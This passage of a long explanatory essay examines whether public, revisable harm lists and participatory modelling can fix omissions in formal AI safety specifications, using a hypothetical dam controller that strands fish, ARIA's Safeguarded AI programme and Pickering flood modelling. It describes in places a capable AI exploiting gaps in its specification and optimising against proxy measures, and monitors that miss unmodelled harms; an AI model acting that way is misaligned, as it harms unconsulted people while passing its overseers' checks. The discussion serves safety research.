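# Can open revision answer the charge that formal AI safety specifications leave harms out?

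## What is the objection to formal specifications, and what is the reply?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a property its makers have specified precisely. Engineers have long used it on flight controllers, medical devices and critical system software. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case in a model of the system. In recent years, some AI researchers have proposed using such proofs to establish the safety of advanced AI. Critics object that a proof protects people only against the harms its writers thought to specify, and that the missing harms fall mostly on people nobody consulted. Defenders reply that they would publish the list of harms, let the people affected help build it, and let anyone petition to change it.

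### What a guarantee consists of

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the approach. A "guaranteed safe" system, as the paper defines it, has three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, using the world model's variables. The verifier checks, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier must approve its outputs before they take effect.

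An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. Let *S* be a set of world states, *A* a set of actions and *O* a set of observations. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The model and the specification both depend on *S*, so somebody has to choose *S* before either can be defined.

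A proof "relative to the world model" shows that the condition written in ψ holds if the world behaves in one of the ways that *m* allows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that itself relies on such methods, describes the guarantees as "only as good as the model". Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof over *n* steps meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that decides once an hour takes 8,760 steps in a year. An error rate of one in a million per step then leaves a guarantee of about 99.1 per cent for the year, and one in ten thousand leaves about 42 per cent. The formula accounts for mistakes in what the model describes, but not for what the model leaves out.

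### A reservoir that passes every check

The 2024 paper lists dams and water supply among the uses for its approach. A verified AI might, for example, operate the gates of a reservoir above a valley. The engineers' world model has three variables: the water level behind the dam, the inflow from the river above, and the position of the gates. In the model, the reservoir gains what flows in and loses what the gates let through, an amount that depends on the water level and the gate position. The specification forbids flooding homes by requiring that the level stay below the lakeside houses and that the gates never release more than the channel through the town below can carry. The verifier proves that the controller meets both conditions for any inflow up to that of the worst storm on record, plus a margin.

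After a storm passes, the controller closes the gates quickly to keep the water it has, and the river below drops within the hour. Fish that had spread into the side channels are left in pools that dry out. A community downstream lives on those fish, and after a few seasons the catch collapses. Yet the system has never broken a rule, and it will pass its next verification.

A river full of fish and a river with fish dying in pools can have the same water level, inflow and gate position. They are then the same state in the model, so any function of the state returns the same value for both. A specification that uses only these three variables therefore can't forbid the second river while permitting the first.

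Engineers could protect the fish indirectly by limiting how fast the gates may close, a rule that needs only the gate position. But they would have to know about the fish to write it, and the right speed depends on the shape of side channels that the model omits. General caution wouldn't lead them to the rule either, because closing the gates fast is safer for the homes downstream.

### The exclusion critique

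The objection comes from work on fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that computer scientists can fall into when they build social criteria into software, and the objection rests on two of them.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a criterion is supposed to hold. One example is a tool that scores defendants before trial, with a guarantee that using certain thresholds will keep racial disparity in treatment below some percentage. Judges follow such scores only some of the time. If a judge departs from them in a biased way, the guarantee may not hold for the court, because it covered only the tool and not the judge's decisions.

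The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of concepts such as fairness, which can depend on procedure and context and be politically contestable. Mathematics cannot settle such disputes. Selbst and colleagues write that to fix the concept in code "is to pick sides". They add that researchers listen to the groups that already have access to them and so become "accidental kingmakers", while the people subject to the technology usually have little say in the choice.

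In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the traps to AI safety and to autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, whose designers already work with mathematical safety guarantees. They warn that a formal metric can become less valid when a system is too rigid to allow for public input. Both papers argue from concepts and examples, and neither counted how often verified systems omit harms or who suffers the omitted harms. The step from fairness to verified safety therefore rests on analogy, though a close one.

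Put as strongly as possible, and applied to verified AI, the exclusion critique runs like this:

1. A proof ranges over the states of a model, so a harm with no place among those states can never make the proof fail.
2. Authors choose variables from what they know and what they answer for. A dam's engineers know hydraulics and answer for flooded homes.
3. The gaps therefore follow a pattern. They fall on people who had no part in the writing, and who are badly placed to get a gap noticed.
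4. A capable system uses the gaps. A controller that must keep homes dry and the reservoir full will exploit whatever freedom the specification leaves it, at the expense of the fish if need be.
5. The certificate then counts against the injured. The operator can answer a complaint with a proof of safety, and the community has only its own account.

Recent work supports several of these steps. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) supports the second and third. It describes safety science as still largely expert-led, with participants tending to be insiders with technical knowledge even in a hazard analysis method premised on considering many stakeholder groups. The framework's own literature supports the fourth. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track actual harm in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises against the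 stand-in. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for agents built on language models, calls the fifth the "completeness illusion", in which a certificate creates a social expectation of safety that the specification may not warrant. It also treats the authorship of specifications as a form of power, and notes that specifications drawn from corporate policy documents may protect the business at the expense of its users.

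*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an omission does not by itself make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. A dam whose gates took two days to close would strand few fish, even if the specification never mentioned them. A critic therefore has to show that the system can actually cause the omitted harm. For the reservoir, this is easy once someone has mentioned fish. The critique still has force because nobody can test for a harm that no one has mentioned.

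### Why the framework's own definition does not catch the fish

Under the 2024 definition, the specification should encode societal risk criteria, the verifier should give a quantitative guarantee, and the world model should cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", with conservative overestimates where feasible. The last criterion is circular as a safeguard against omissions, because the specification determines which effects are relevant. The specification for the reservoir covers only homes, so the world model may leave out effects on fish and still satisfy the criterion in full. Since the specification can use only the world model's variables, it then cannot include those effects.

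The criterion is sensible engineering advice, because nobody can model everything. The paper states that a world model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the context of use. But the result is misleading when people read it as "safe" without that condition. The paper ranks specifications from Level 0 (none) to Level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context). The reservoir specification is at about Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. The exclusion critique would stop applying only at Level 7, and nobody claims to be near it.

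A general definition of harm would not solve the problem of omitted harms either. The paper's appendix offers one as a starting point. Roughly, an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have brought about a better one. If the default is a normal catch and the alternative is closing the gates slowly, then closing them quickly plainly harms the fishing community. But whoever writes the model has to supply the outcomes, their values and the default.

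The framework's world models can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns probabilities to the possibilities, while Knightian uncertainty lists them without probabilities. Instead of predicting what people will do, a model can specify a class of behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. Defenders distinguish soundness from completeness here. A model that specifies only that the temperature is below 50 degrees leaves out almost everything about the temperature, but it can still be correct, so a guarantee that rests on it can hold.

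Allowing for uncertainty works for variables that are on the list. The engineers can double the worst inflow, let the gates jam at random, and assign probabilities to a thousand rival models of the river. But every model still takes in and predicts only the level, inflow and gate position, so adding uncertainty never adds a fourth variable. Monitoring after deployment has the same limitation. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands over to a backup controller when they diverge. On the day the fish die, the level, inflow and gate position all match the predictions, so the monitor does not hand over control.

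Using a richer world model only moves the problem from the model to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss ambitious world models that rest on verified abstractions of the laws of physics. Such a model might contain the fish as matter in motion, but somebody would still have to write into the specification which arrangements of matter are stranded fish, and that they are unacceptable.

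### What the framework's defenders say

Of the three criteria, only the one about societal risk leaves real room for public involvement. The paper says that collective deliberation should "ideally" determine the risk criteria, but this is weak because a developer who deliberated with nobody could still meet the definition. The paper says it concentrates on the technical side of the problem, and it does not set out who would deliberate or how.

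The paper's better argument is that a written specification can be inspected. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, which lets regulators and the public challenge them. A written specification allows the same for AI. The paper adds that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and most need some formal statement of what the system should do. This seems right. A gate controller trained on operators' ratings would strand the fish just as easily, and there would be no list of three variables that people could read and see was incomplete.

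Defenders have since responded to critics by narrowing their claim and adding to the proposal. They do not promise complete safety. They consider the approach poorly suited to chatbots but well suited to domains with solid science behind them, such as power grids and supply chains. For each context, they would specify regions of the state space that a system must not enter, rather than try to formalize all human preferences. To find gaps in a draft specification, they would use narrow AI tools to generate surprising implications and counterexamples. They also want models and specifications kept under version control, with tools for joint editing. They see the approach as better than less explicit methods in one respect, because a wide range of people can read a specification and respond to it.

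Limiting specifications to well-understood domains helps less than it might seem to. The hydraulics of a reservoir are well understood, yet the specification still left out the fish. The AI tools could help more. A counterexample search within the three-variable model can't reveal that the fish are missing, but a language model trained on a wide range of writing about dams might well suggest adding them. It is less likely to identify which side channels this community fishes, or in which month. Inspecting the list for omissions helps only if people know it exists, can read it, and have somewhere to report what they find.

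### The reply, and the conditions it needs

The reply to the exclusion critique takes those last three conditions as a design brief. It needs a few terms. The harm ontology, or list of harms for short, is the formal list of kinds of harm against which the verifier checks a system, together with the variables that represent them and the relations between them. A harm variable is a quantity or a yes/no condition in the world model that records whether, or how much of, a harm occurs. The reply then has three parts:

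- Participatory modelling: the people who live in or are affected by a system help to build or revise the model of it.
- Public versions: anyone can see what the list contains, who changed it and when. ARIA, the British research funding agency, is paying for modelling tools that could support this.
- A petition channel: outsiders can ask for a harm to be added and are owed a reasoned answer from the maintainer, the body that decides which changes enter the list.

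In the reservoir case, the community would read the published list, see that it omits fish, and petition. The maintainer would accept, modellers would add a harm variable for stranding and a relation that ties it to how fast the river falls, and the specification would gain a limit. The next step would be re-verification, which means establishing the guarantee again after the model, the specification or the system has changed. The old controller would presumably fail re-verification, and the operator would have to replace or retrain it.

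Others have arrived at parts of this independently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends public libraries of specifications with explicit authorship and versions, to protect against what it calls "opaque specification capture". In *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, participants argue for involving outsiders because critical information about complex systems is scattered among many stakeholders and because democratic principle gives those affected a voice. These are reasons to expect that participation would help, but they are not trials of it on a formal specification.

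In theory, the reply is strong against the framing trap because it provides a way to widen the frame, but it is weaker against the formalism trap. Anyone can reopen the list of harms, which partly answers the complaint that code fixes the meaning of contested concepts. However, the verifier still uses one definition of each harm at any given time, and some of the people affected may reject that definition or object to measuring the harm at all.

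The reply also depends on a chain of conditions:

| What has to hold | At the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the missing harm | The community connects its empty nets with the gates upstream |
| The harm can take formal shape | Modellers find a usable measure of stranding |
| Admission is on fair terms | The maintainer does not demand proof that only the dam's operator could afford |
| Admission comes in time | The limit takes effect while there are still fish |
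| The first list does not crowd out later entries | Nobody treats fish as a minor footnote to flooding |
| Checking again is affordable | The operator can re-verify without abandoning either the guarantee or the new entry |

The revision lag is the time from the first credible report of a harm until checks on deployed systems include it.

The reply works only if all six conditions hold. If each held four times in five, independently of the rest, open revision would correct the omission of a harm about 26 per cent of the time. This figure is only illustrative, and real conditions are not independent, but it shows why success at one stage, such as a lively public consultation, is weak evidence that the whole process works.

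Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of guarantees to fall over time, because once good specifications and methods exist, developers can use them to verify each new system cheaply. Keeping the list of harms open could also reduce that saving, because each revision changes the specification.

### Whether such a system exists

Verified AI exists in narrow forms. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) describes an industrial case in which analysts formally demonstrated that a component dealing with ruptured anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms met its specification and withstood realistic disturbances in its input data. The broader programme is still research, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists world models with formal guarantees among the areas that need work. According to *The Missing Layer* (2026), turning people's intentions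 into machine-checkable specifications has not yet matured into an engineering discipline. The essay presents a prototype called CARMA to show that the missing tools could be built.

No known verified AI system has a publicly revisable list of harms, so the reply is still a proposal, untested in the setting its defenders intend. The closest experience comes from people who have built and revised models of rivers, fisheries and epidemics together with those affected by the results.

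## How would an open, versioned list of harms work?

No verified AI system has such a list yet, so a description of the procedure has to draw on public ontologies in other fields and the plans of researchers building the tools. The example here is the stranded fish at the reservoir.

### One harm, from report to release

The procedure begins when someone who fishes the side channels finds pools of dead fish the morning after a storm and tells the council, the operator or a local newspaper. The revision lag starts before anyone reports the fish. Rivers also strand fish when natural floods recede, so people may see nothing unusual in the dead fish, and they may not know that software operates the gates. If the operator published hourly gate positions, people could more easily connect the deaths to the gates.

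Anyone who finds the published list and sees that fish are missing can petition the maintainer to add them. The petitioner can describe what happened, where and when, and who was harmed. Few petitioners could propose a variable, so a form that required one would stop most of them.

The maintainer's staff then check whether an existing entry covers the harm in each petition, whether others have reported it, and whether the controller could cause it. They also decide whether the harm is in scope, and can reject it on that ground without weighing it. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an Indian database of AI risks, counts a risk as in scope if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. Stranding passes this test, because a new controller could close the gates more slowly. The loss of migrating fish that cannot get past the dam would fail, because the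 wall blocks them whatever the gates do.

Modellers now have to translate the complaint into a variable and a condition. Let *h*ₜ be the river level, in centimetres, at the mouths of the side channels in hour *t*, and let *h*\* be the level below which the channels lose their connection to the river. One possible harm variable is:

*X*ₜ = 1 if *h*ₜ₋₁ ≥ *h*\* > *h*ₜ and *h*ₜ₋₁ − *h*ₜ > *r*; otherwise *X*ₜ = 0.

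In words, *X* equals 1 in any hour when the river drops below the channel mouths while falling by more than *r* centimetres. The specification could then require that the probability of even one such hour in a fishing season be at most *p*. To support this, the world model needs a relation that predicts the river level from the gate position, and its state has to include the previous hour's level as well as the current one.

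Different people can supply the three numbers. People who fish the channels know roughly where *h*\* lies, and a biologist can estimate *r*, the fastest fall that the fish can escape. No measurement settles *p*, because it expresses how much loss is acceptable. If one engineer fills in all three, the translation goes wrong without anyone noticing. Ammann directs a research programme at ARIA, and in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she plans interfaces that help stakeholders state requirements even when their knowledge is tacit or spread over several people. One example she gives of a condition the programme wants to express is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. At a dam, somebody has to decide what "doing nothing" means. It could mean leaving the gates where the storm left them or having no dam, and the two baselines allow for different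 amounts of stranding.

The petitioner and the maintainer also need evidence that the gates are killing the fish. They could compare the dates and counts of dead fish with the gate logs, but the operator holds those logs, so the petition can stall until the operator releases them.

The maintainer then adds the harm to the list, rejects it or adds it in a different form, and publishes reasons. The reasons should cover the numbers as well as the entry, because if the maintainer sets *p* at a level that the current controller already meets, fish will keep dying at the same rate after they are added to the list.

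An accepted harm takes effect in a new published version, where it may conflict with other changes. Suppose the water company has meanwhile secured a rule that the reservoir must always hold a drinking-water reserve. Closing the gates slowly after a small storm in a dry year, as the fish rule requires, might breach the reserve rule. Ammann plans version control in which a failed merge identifies the violated constraint, whereas ordinary tools show only that two texts differ. The maintainer would learn that the two rules conflict, but would still have to decide which should take priority.

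Re-verification can reject the old controller and also a new one that is safe. Verifiers often use deliberately pessimistic estimates, and if the estimate of how fast the river falls is too pessimistic, no proof will succeed. The modellers can then improve the estimate or persuade the maintainer to raise *r* or *p*.

Finally, the operator installs the new controller, and the revision lag ends. Someone outside the company should confirm that the controller at the dam is the one that passed. Ammann treats this as an open problem: people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

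### Versions, identifiers and old certificates

Biologists have long maintained and revised a shared list called the Gene Ontology, a public vocabulary for describing what genes do. Its editors take requests through a public issue tracker, where anyone can read the discussion of a proposed change. Each term has a permanent number that carries no meaning, so the editors can rename a term without breaking the databases that refer to it. If the meaning changes, they issue a new number. They mark unwanted terms as obsolete instead of deleting them and, where possible, point users to a replacement or to others to consider. When they merge two terms, the surviving term keeps the other's number as a secondary identifier.

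A list of harms needs these rules even more, because safety certificates refer to it. A certificate makes a claim about particular versions, for example that controller 3 meets list 12 relative to model 8. If an entry on the list later changes its meaning under the same number, people will read the old certificate as a promise that nobody made. What an old certificate is still worth depends on the kind of change:

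| Change | Example at the reservoir | What the old certificate still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Stranding joins flooding | The limit on flooding, and nothing about fish |
| Splitting | Stranding becomes two entries, for young and adult fish | The old limit for each part, but no stricter one |
| Merging | Stranding in the upper and the lower channels becomes one entry | At most the sum of the two old limits |
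| Redefining | The dangerous rate of fall drops from 10 to 5 centimetres an hour | Nothing about falls between 5 and 10 centimetres |
| Deprecating | The maintainer retires an entry | The same as before, because the entry remains readable |

The rows on splitting and merging follow from elementary probability. If the chance of stranding any fish is at most *p*, the chance of stranding young fish is also at most *p*, because stranding young fish is one way of stranding fish. For merging, the chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the limits are 2 per cent on the upper channels and 2 per cent on the lower, the old certificate guarantees a limit of 4 per cent for the merged entry. If the maintainer wants a limit of 3 per cent, the operator needs a new proof.

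Merging can also weaken protection without removing anything from the list. Under a single limit of 4 per cent, a controller may put the whole 4 per cent on the lower channels, where before it could put only 2. This would halve the protection of the families who fish there, though it would look like a routine edit. Raising *r* has a similar effect, since fewer falls then count as dangerous. Every old certificate would remain valid, so no failed proof would alert anyone. The main defence against both kinds of change is a public record of who changed what, and why, provided that somebody who cares about the lower channels reads it.

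ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is paying mathematicians and computer scientists to define modelling languages whose files allow version control from the start. In Ammann's plan, the tools would also preserve abandoned branches and dead ends, so a later petitioner could see that someone had already raised the fish and what came of it. She wants the tools to be open source by default, but expects some applications to have proprietary or sensitive parts. This matters for the reply to the exclusion critique, because an operator could use the open-source tools and still keep its list of harms private.

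The Gene Ontology is good evidence that a public vocabulary can change continually while its users keep track of it. It is weaker evidence about how disruptive changes to a list of harms would be. When the Gene Ontology's editors alter a term, curators have to correct records, but altering a harm variable can invalidate the proof that a working dam relies on. Requests for changes to the Gene Ontology also come mostly from biologists, who have similar training to the editors and know what a good request looks like, while the fishing community has neither advantage.

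### Choices in designing a petition channel

Whoever sets up the channel has to decide who may file petitions. Limiting filing to people with a demonstrated loss would keep out the operator's rivals and campaigners who want the dam gone, but also the biologist who could have predicted the stranding. It seems better to let anyone file and give priority to people who live with the harm, since the maintainer could then consider warnings like the biologist's and still reject bad petitions.

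A petition should only have to state what happened, where, when, and how to reach the petitioner. The maintainer then has to pay modellers to translate it, or the task will fall to the operator's engineers, who wrote the list that left out the fish. How people can submit a petition matters as much as what it contains, because someone who would never open an issue tracker can send a voice note. Aggarwal and colleagues plan to collect incidents and local terms through WhatsApp voice notes and studies at the level of the panchayat, the Indian village council.

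Deadlines do little unless the rules also set out what happens when the maintainer misses one. If the petition lapses, a maintainer who dislikes it can refuse it without giving reasons, just by waiting. If the harm enters the list provisionally, the maintainer has a reason to decide on time, though some weak entries will get in during busy months. An unnecessary limit on closing speed wastes some water but can be lifted later, whereas a lost fishery may not come back. That favours provisional entry in this case, though not necessarily in one where the new rule might endanger homes.

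A body other than the maintainer needs to hear appeals, and the operator should be able to appeal too. Later edits should also be open to appeal. Otherwise a community could win an entry one year and lose it the next through a merger or a change to *r*, with no new decision to contest.

An open list also needs a rule for where each admitted harm applies. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a universal risk database is often counterproductive, because the form and importance of a risk vary with place. For example, the operator of a dam in a gorge with no side channels would gain nothing from checking for fish stranding. But if each valley keeps its own list, every fishing community has to discover the same harm for itself. A shared list could include the harm and the form of its variable, and let each valley set *h*\*, *r* and *p*.

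The hardest choice is what deployed systems do while a petition is pending. The operator could carry on, switch to a backup controller, or take the system out of service. Carrying on leaves the people who reported the harm to bear all the effects of the delay. A backup controller helps only if it closes the gates more slowly than the main one. At the reservoir, a temporary cap on closing speed would be easier. The existing model can already express such a cap, so the verifier can check straight away that a capped controller still protects the homes. The modellers can build the proper variable in the meantime. This works because an existing variable happens to control the harm. If the damage had come from the temperature of the released water, the three-variable model would have had no relevant variable to cap.

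### What ARIA has funded

ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to build what it calls gatekeepers, which use a formal world model and safety specifications to check the behaviour of other AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for the programme's social side, offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA wanted ways for stakeholders to deliberate about specifications, methods for bargaining over differences they can't resolve, and tools for governing the results.

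One idea in the call shows how easily a harm can be left out again. ARIA wanted to extend and adapt societal risk curves, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. These curves plot how often accidents occur against how many people they kill, so emptying a river of fish counts as zero. For the reservoir, somebody would have to change what the curves measure.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* later funded six teams. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads work on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill leads a project on aggregating people's safety preferences. Pascal Berrang and colleagues are working on verification that preserves privacy, which bears on whether outsiders can check a proof about a system they are not allowed to inspect. The Institute for Law & AI is working on AI that follows the law, the Meaning Alignment Institute on better formal models of society,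 and the Centre for Future Generations on the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI.

Ovadya's project comes closest to the first half of the reservoir procedure. Staff at the AI & Democracy Foundation say they have designed or led more than 30 deliberative processes for governments and public utilities. In its description of the ARIA work, *Adoption* says the team designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. Such a process can get harm to fish into the first specification if the right people attend, but a community that discovers the harm two years later needs a channel that is still open.

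Brill's project has produced a detailed answer to the narrower question of how a group should settle numbers like *p* and *r* when its members disagree. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for combining people's views when each person ranks the options and says which ones they accept. The rules exclude options that society should not consent to and leave the choice among the rest to someone else. This suits a safety specification, which also defines what is permissible without choosing the action.

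One of their rules, the disapproval veto core, protects minorities. A group *S* among *n* people can block an option if nobody in *S* accepts it and everyone in *S* prefers more than a share 1 − |*S*|/*n* of the options to it. Suppose that 100 people consider ten possible limits on closing speed. The 25 who fish prefer slower limits, and the other 75 prefer faster ones. The threshold for the 25 is 75 per cent. They prefer nine of the ten limits to the fastest, eight to the second fastest and seven to the third fastest, so they can block the fastest two, both of which a majority vote might have approved. The threshold for the other 75 is 25 per cent, so they can block the slowest seven. If each side rejects everything it can block, only the third-fastest limit remains.

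The rule also identifies which group blocked an option, and a maintainer could include that in its published reasons. But a group has less protection when it makes up a smaller share of the voters. If the same 25 people live among 10,000 voters, they can block an option only if they prefer more than 99.75 per cent of the options to it. With ten options, they can prefer at most nine to it, or 90 per cent, so they can block nothing. The result also depends on which options the operator lists. If it lists eight fast limits and two slow ones, 25 voters in 100 can block only two of the eight fast ones.

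Dong and colleagues also propose a variant, the approval-weighted veto core, in which a group's blocking power depends on how many people approve of the option it challenges. This would presumably make it harder for the 25 to block a limit that the other 75 like. In experiments on five datasets, covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions, rules that violated one of the paper's principles in theory also violated it in practice. The method could help a maintainer set *p* and *r* once fish are on the list. But it takes the voters and options as given, and the exclusion critique is largely about who chooses them.

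The 18 months started in March 2025 and ended around September 2026, the month Dong and colleagues published. At least one grantee, the Centre for Future Generations, is also moving its advanced AI work to a new foundation, Arq, as it announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. Changes like this are normal among grant-funded groups, but a list of harms needs a maintainer for as long as the systems run. Ammann lists long-term stewardship of the open-source tools among her programme's open questions.

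ARIA planned a second phase, with £1 million for evaluating the societal impact of Safeguarded AI systems, and expected to issue the call around late 2026. As of October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists only a cybersecurity call as open, so ARIA has yet to invite applications for the second phase but has not necessarily dropped it.

Meanwhile, the rest of the programme has moved away from cases like the reservoir. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. It has dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, though Ammann still names water operations among the domains the tools might eventually serve. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals. This is serious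 consultation, but it draws on the people who run the system rather than on patients who go without a drug, who are in the same position as the fishing community.

Ammann also reports that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. Without it, a list of harms constrains only operators who choose verification or whose regulators require it. A petitioner might get fish added to the list, but the next dam along the river could still use an AI that nobody checks against any list.

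### A versioned risk list in India

The ASTRA proposal, from researchers at Ashoka University and partner organisations in India, is the closest to a public list of AI harms of the kind the reply describes. Aggarwal and colleagues published it in February 2026 because they found that existing taxonomies left out Indian conditions. Their main example is caste bias, which Western lists omit and which takes forms an outsider would miss. For instance, many Indians use initials to hide the caste that a surname would reveal, which complicates both privacy protection and bias detection.

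The list was built from documented cases of harm, mainly in education and lending. Cases that stemmed from the design of an AI system were separated from other risks and grouped by shared features. This produced 37 classes of risk, each tied to an actual event and the harm it caused. One class covers lending models that learn from the credit histories of upper-caste, urban borrowers and so reproduce caste exclusion. The method can find harms that a committee of engineers would not think of, but only if someone has already documented them. The first version relies on what journalists and academics had noticed, and later versions are to add interviews and surveys with stakeholders.

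The versioning is also still a plan. Aggarwal and colleagues intend to release the list in JSON-LD, a format that lets software follow the links between entries. The list would have permanent web addresses and multilingual glossaries, and the public could comment through Git, a version control system. As they study new fields such as agriculture and healthcare, they would add classes and retire obsolete ones. They would also estimate the frequency and severity of each class and update those estimates as incident reports arrive.

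ASTRA would supply much of the first half of the procedure, from the report to the published entry. Its entries are categories described in words, which an auditor can use but a verifier can't. Before a verifier could check a lending system for caste exclusion, somebody would have to define a variable for that harm, even though applicants may conceal their caste and the lender may have no record of it.

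## Does participatory modelling in environmental practice bring in what experts left out?

Environmental researchers have practised participatory modelling since at least the 1990s. They have worked with the people who depend on rivers, fisheries and other natural resources to build models of them, usually to inform management decisions.

In Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, residents changed what a flood model contained, and a flood scheme followed. This well-documented case is encouraging, but it supports the claim that open revision can bring in omitted harms less directly than it first appears to, because the residents' main worry was flooded homes, which the official models already covered. The residents mostly added a way to prevent that harm.

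### How people build a model together

*Participatory Model Construction and Model Use in Natural Resource Management* (Bots and van Daalen, 2008) describes modelling as a cycle. An analyst first decides which questions the model should answer, what type of model it will be and how far outsiders will take part. Modellers then build it, people use it, and the results raise questions for another round.

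Those early choices can exclude a harm. Bots and van Daalen sort models by whether they represent the physical system, the people who use it, and the social relations between those people. The three-variable reservoir model covers only the physical system. If the analyst picks that type of model before inviting anyone, the community can add the biology of stranded fish, but not the losses of the families who live on the catch.

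Someone also has to choose the participants, and it is easiest to invite organisations. *Evaluating natural capital performance of urban development through system dynamics* describes one such project in Thamesmead, London. Each workshop had 10 to 15 people from bodies such as developers, regulators, charities and local government. A family that fishes a side channel and belongs to no association would probably not hear about a workshop like this.

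The participants then say what matters to them and what causes what. Many groups draw this as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join causes to effects and some chains lead back to their start. At the reservoir, one chain would run from faster gate closing to a faster fall in the river, more stranded fish and a smaller catch. If a smaller catch makes families fish the remaining channels harder, the stock shrinks again and the chain becomes a loop.

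Next, modellers replace the arrows with equations. Let *F*ₜ be the number of fish in season *t*. Then

*F*ₜ₊₁ = *F*ₜ + *b*ₜ − *c*ₜ − *s*ₜ,

where *b*ₜ is the number of young fish that join the stock, *c*ₜ is the catch and *s*ₜ is the number stranded. Anyone in the room can propose *s*ₜ by drawing an arrow. Working out how *s*ₜ depends on the gates usually takes a modeller, and it takes data, such as counts of dead fish after falls of different speeds. A modeller who has no counts can try a range of plausible values or drop the term. Dropping it amounts to assuming that *s*ₜ is always zero, which the fishing community knows to be false.

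| Step | At the reservoir | Who can add a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and type of model | The analyst decides whether the model is about water or also about livelihoods | The analyst, unless outsiders help to write the brief |
| Choosing participants | The convener decides whether to invite people who fish | Nobody yet, but the choice limits who can do so later |
| Saying what matters | A participant brings photographs of dead fish | Anyone in the room |
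| Drawing causes | The group links the gates to the catch | Anyone in the room |
| Quantifying | The modeller writes an equation for stranding | Usually only the modeller, who can also remove one |
| Testing | The group compares the model with past seasons | Anyone can point out an error, but the modeller has to repair it |
| Using the result | The group tries slower gate speeds | Anyone can ask, though a new variable means going back several steps |

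*Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical project, which planned the management of a river basin in Portugal over nine months. Fifty-seven people came to the first workshop to define the problem and sketch its causes. Only 17 came to the second, where they turned the sketch into a structure with 91 variables, and 20 came to the third to try out policies. Between workshops, the researchers wrote the equations, set the parameters and tested the model themselves, so the participants were absent from the step at which a variable is easiest to lose.

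### What the residents of Pickering added

The town of Pickering lies on Pickering Beck, a stream below the North York Moors. After floods in 1999 and 2000, the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk, applied to build flood walls along the beck. Residents objected that the walls would raise the risk for some properties and spoil the look of the town, and that the Agency had consulted too little. The Agency withdrew the plan and hired consultants, who compared eight options in 2003, but no defence work followed.

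In June 2007, researchers from Oxford, Durham and Newcastle universities put up notices around Pickering asking for five people to join a year-long study of flooding. Two weeks later, the town flooded badly. Eight residents joined, and together with the researchers they called themselves the Ryedale Flood Research Group. According to the group's *Making Space for People* (2008), they held six main meetings on Tuesday evenings between September 2007 and July 2008, with extra sessions for reading official reports and sharing material. The meetings ran for three hours or more, and only two residents missed any.

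The residents first wanted to know whether the researchers worked for the Environment Agency, which some people in the town deeply distrusted. The researchers did not, and the research councils funded their work. At the second meeting, the group corrected the Agency's flood maps from memory and marked places where something might be done, without worrying about cost or feasibility. One idea was to hold water back upstream behind several small earth dams, called bunds, and the other was to clear vegetation and sediment from the rivers.

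The scientists had originally planned to use a research model called CRUM2D to test whether land that absorbs more rain would lower flood peaks. CRUM2D could not represent bunds, but they had also been writing a much simpler program as a teaching aid, which could. At the third meeting, members used it to place bunds of different heights on a map of the catchment and see how they affected the flow through the town. Afterwards the scientists dropped CRUM2D and developed the simple program instead. One of them told Landström and colleagues that "we let the science question be framed by the competency group" (the team's name for this kind of collaboration).

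In the new model, each bund lets the stream through an opening up to a set flow and holds back the rest until it is full. The volume it can hold is

*V* = *a* Σ (*w* − *z*ᵢ),

where *w* is the height of the water surface when the bund is full, *z*ᵢ is the height of the ground in each flooded grid square, and *a* is the area of a square. It is simple enough to run on a laptop during a meeting, and members could see a rough cost for each bund they tried.

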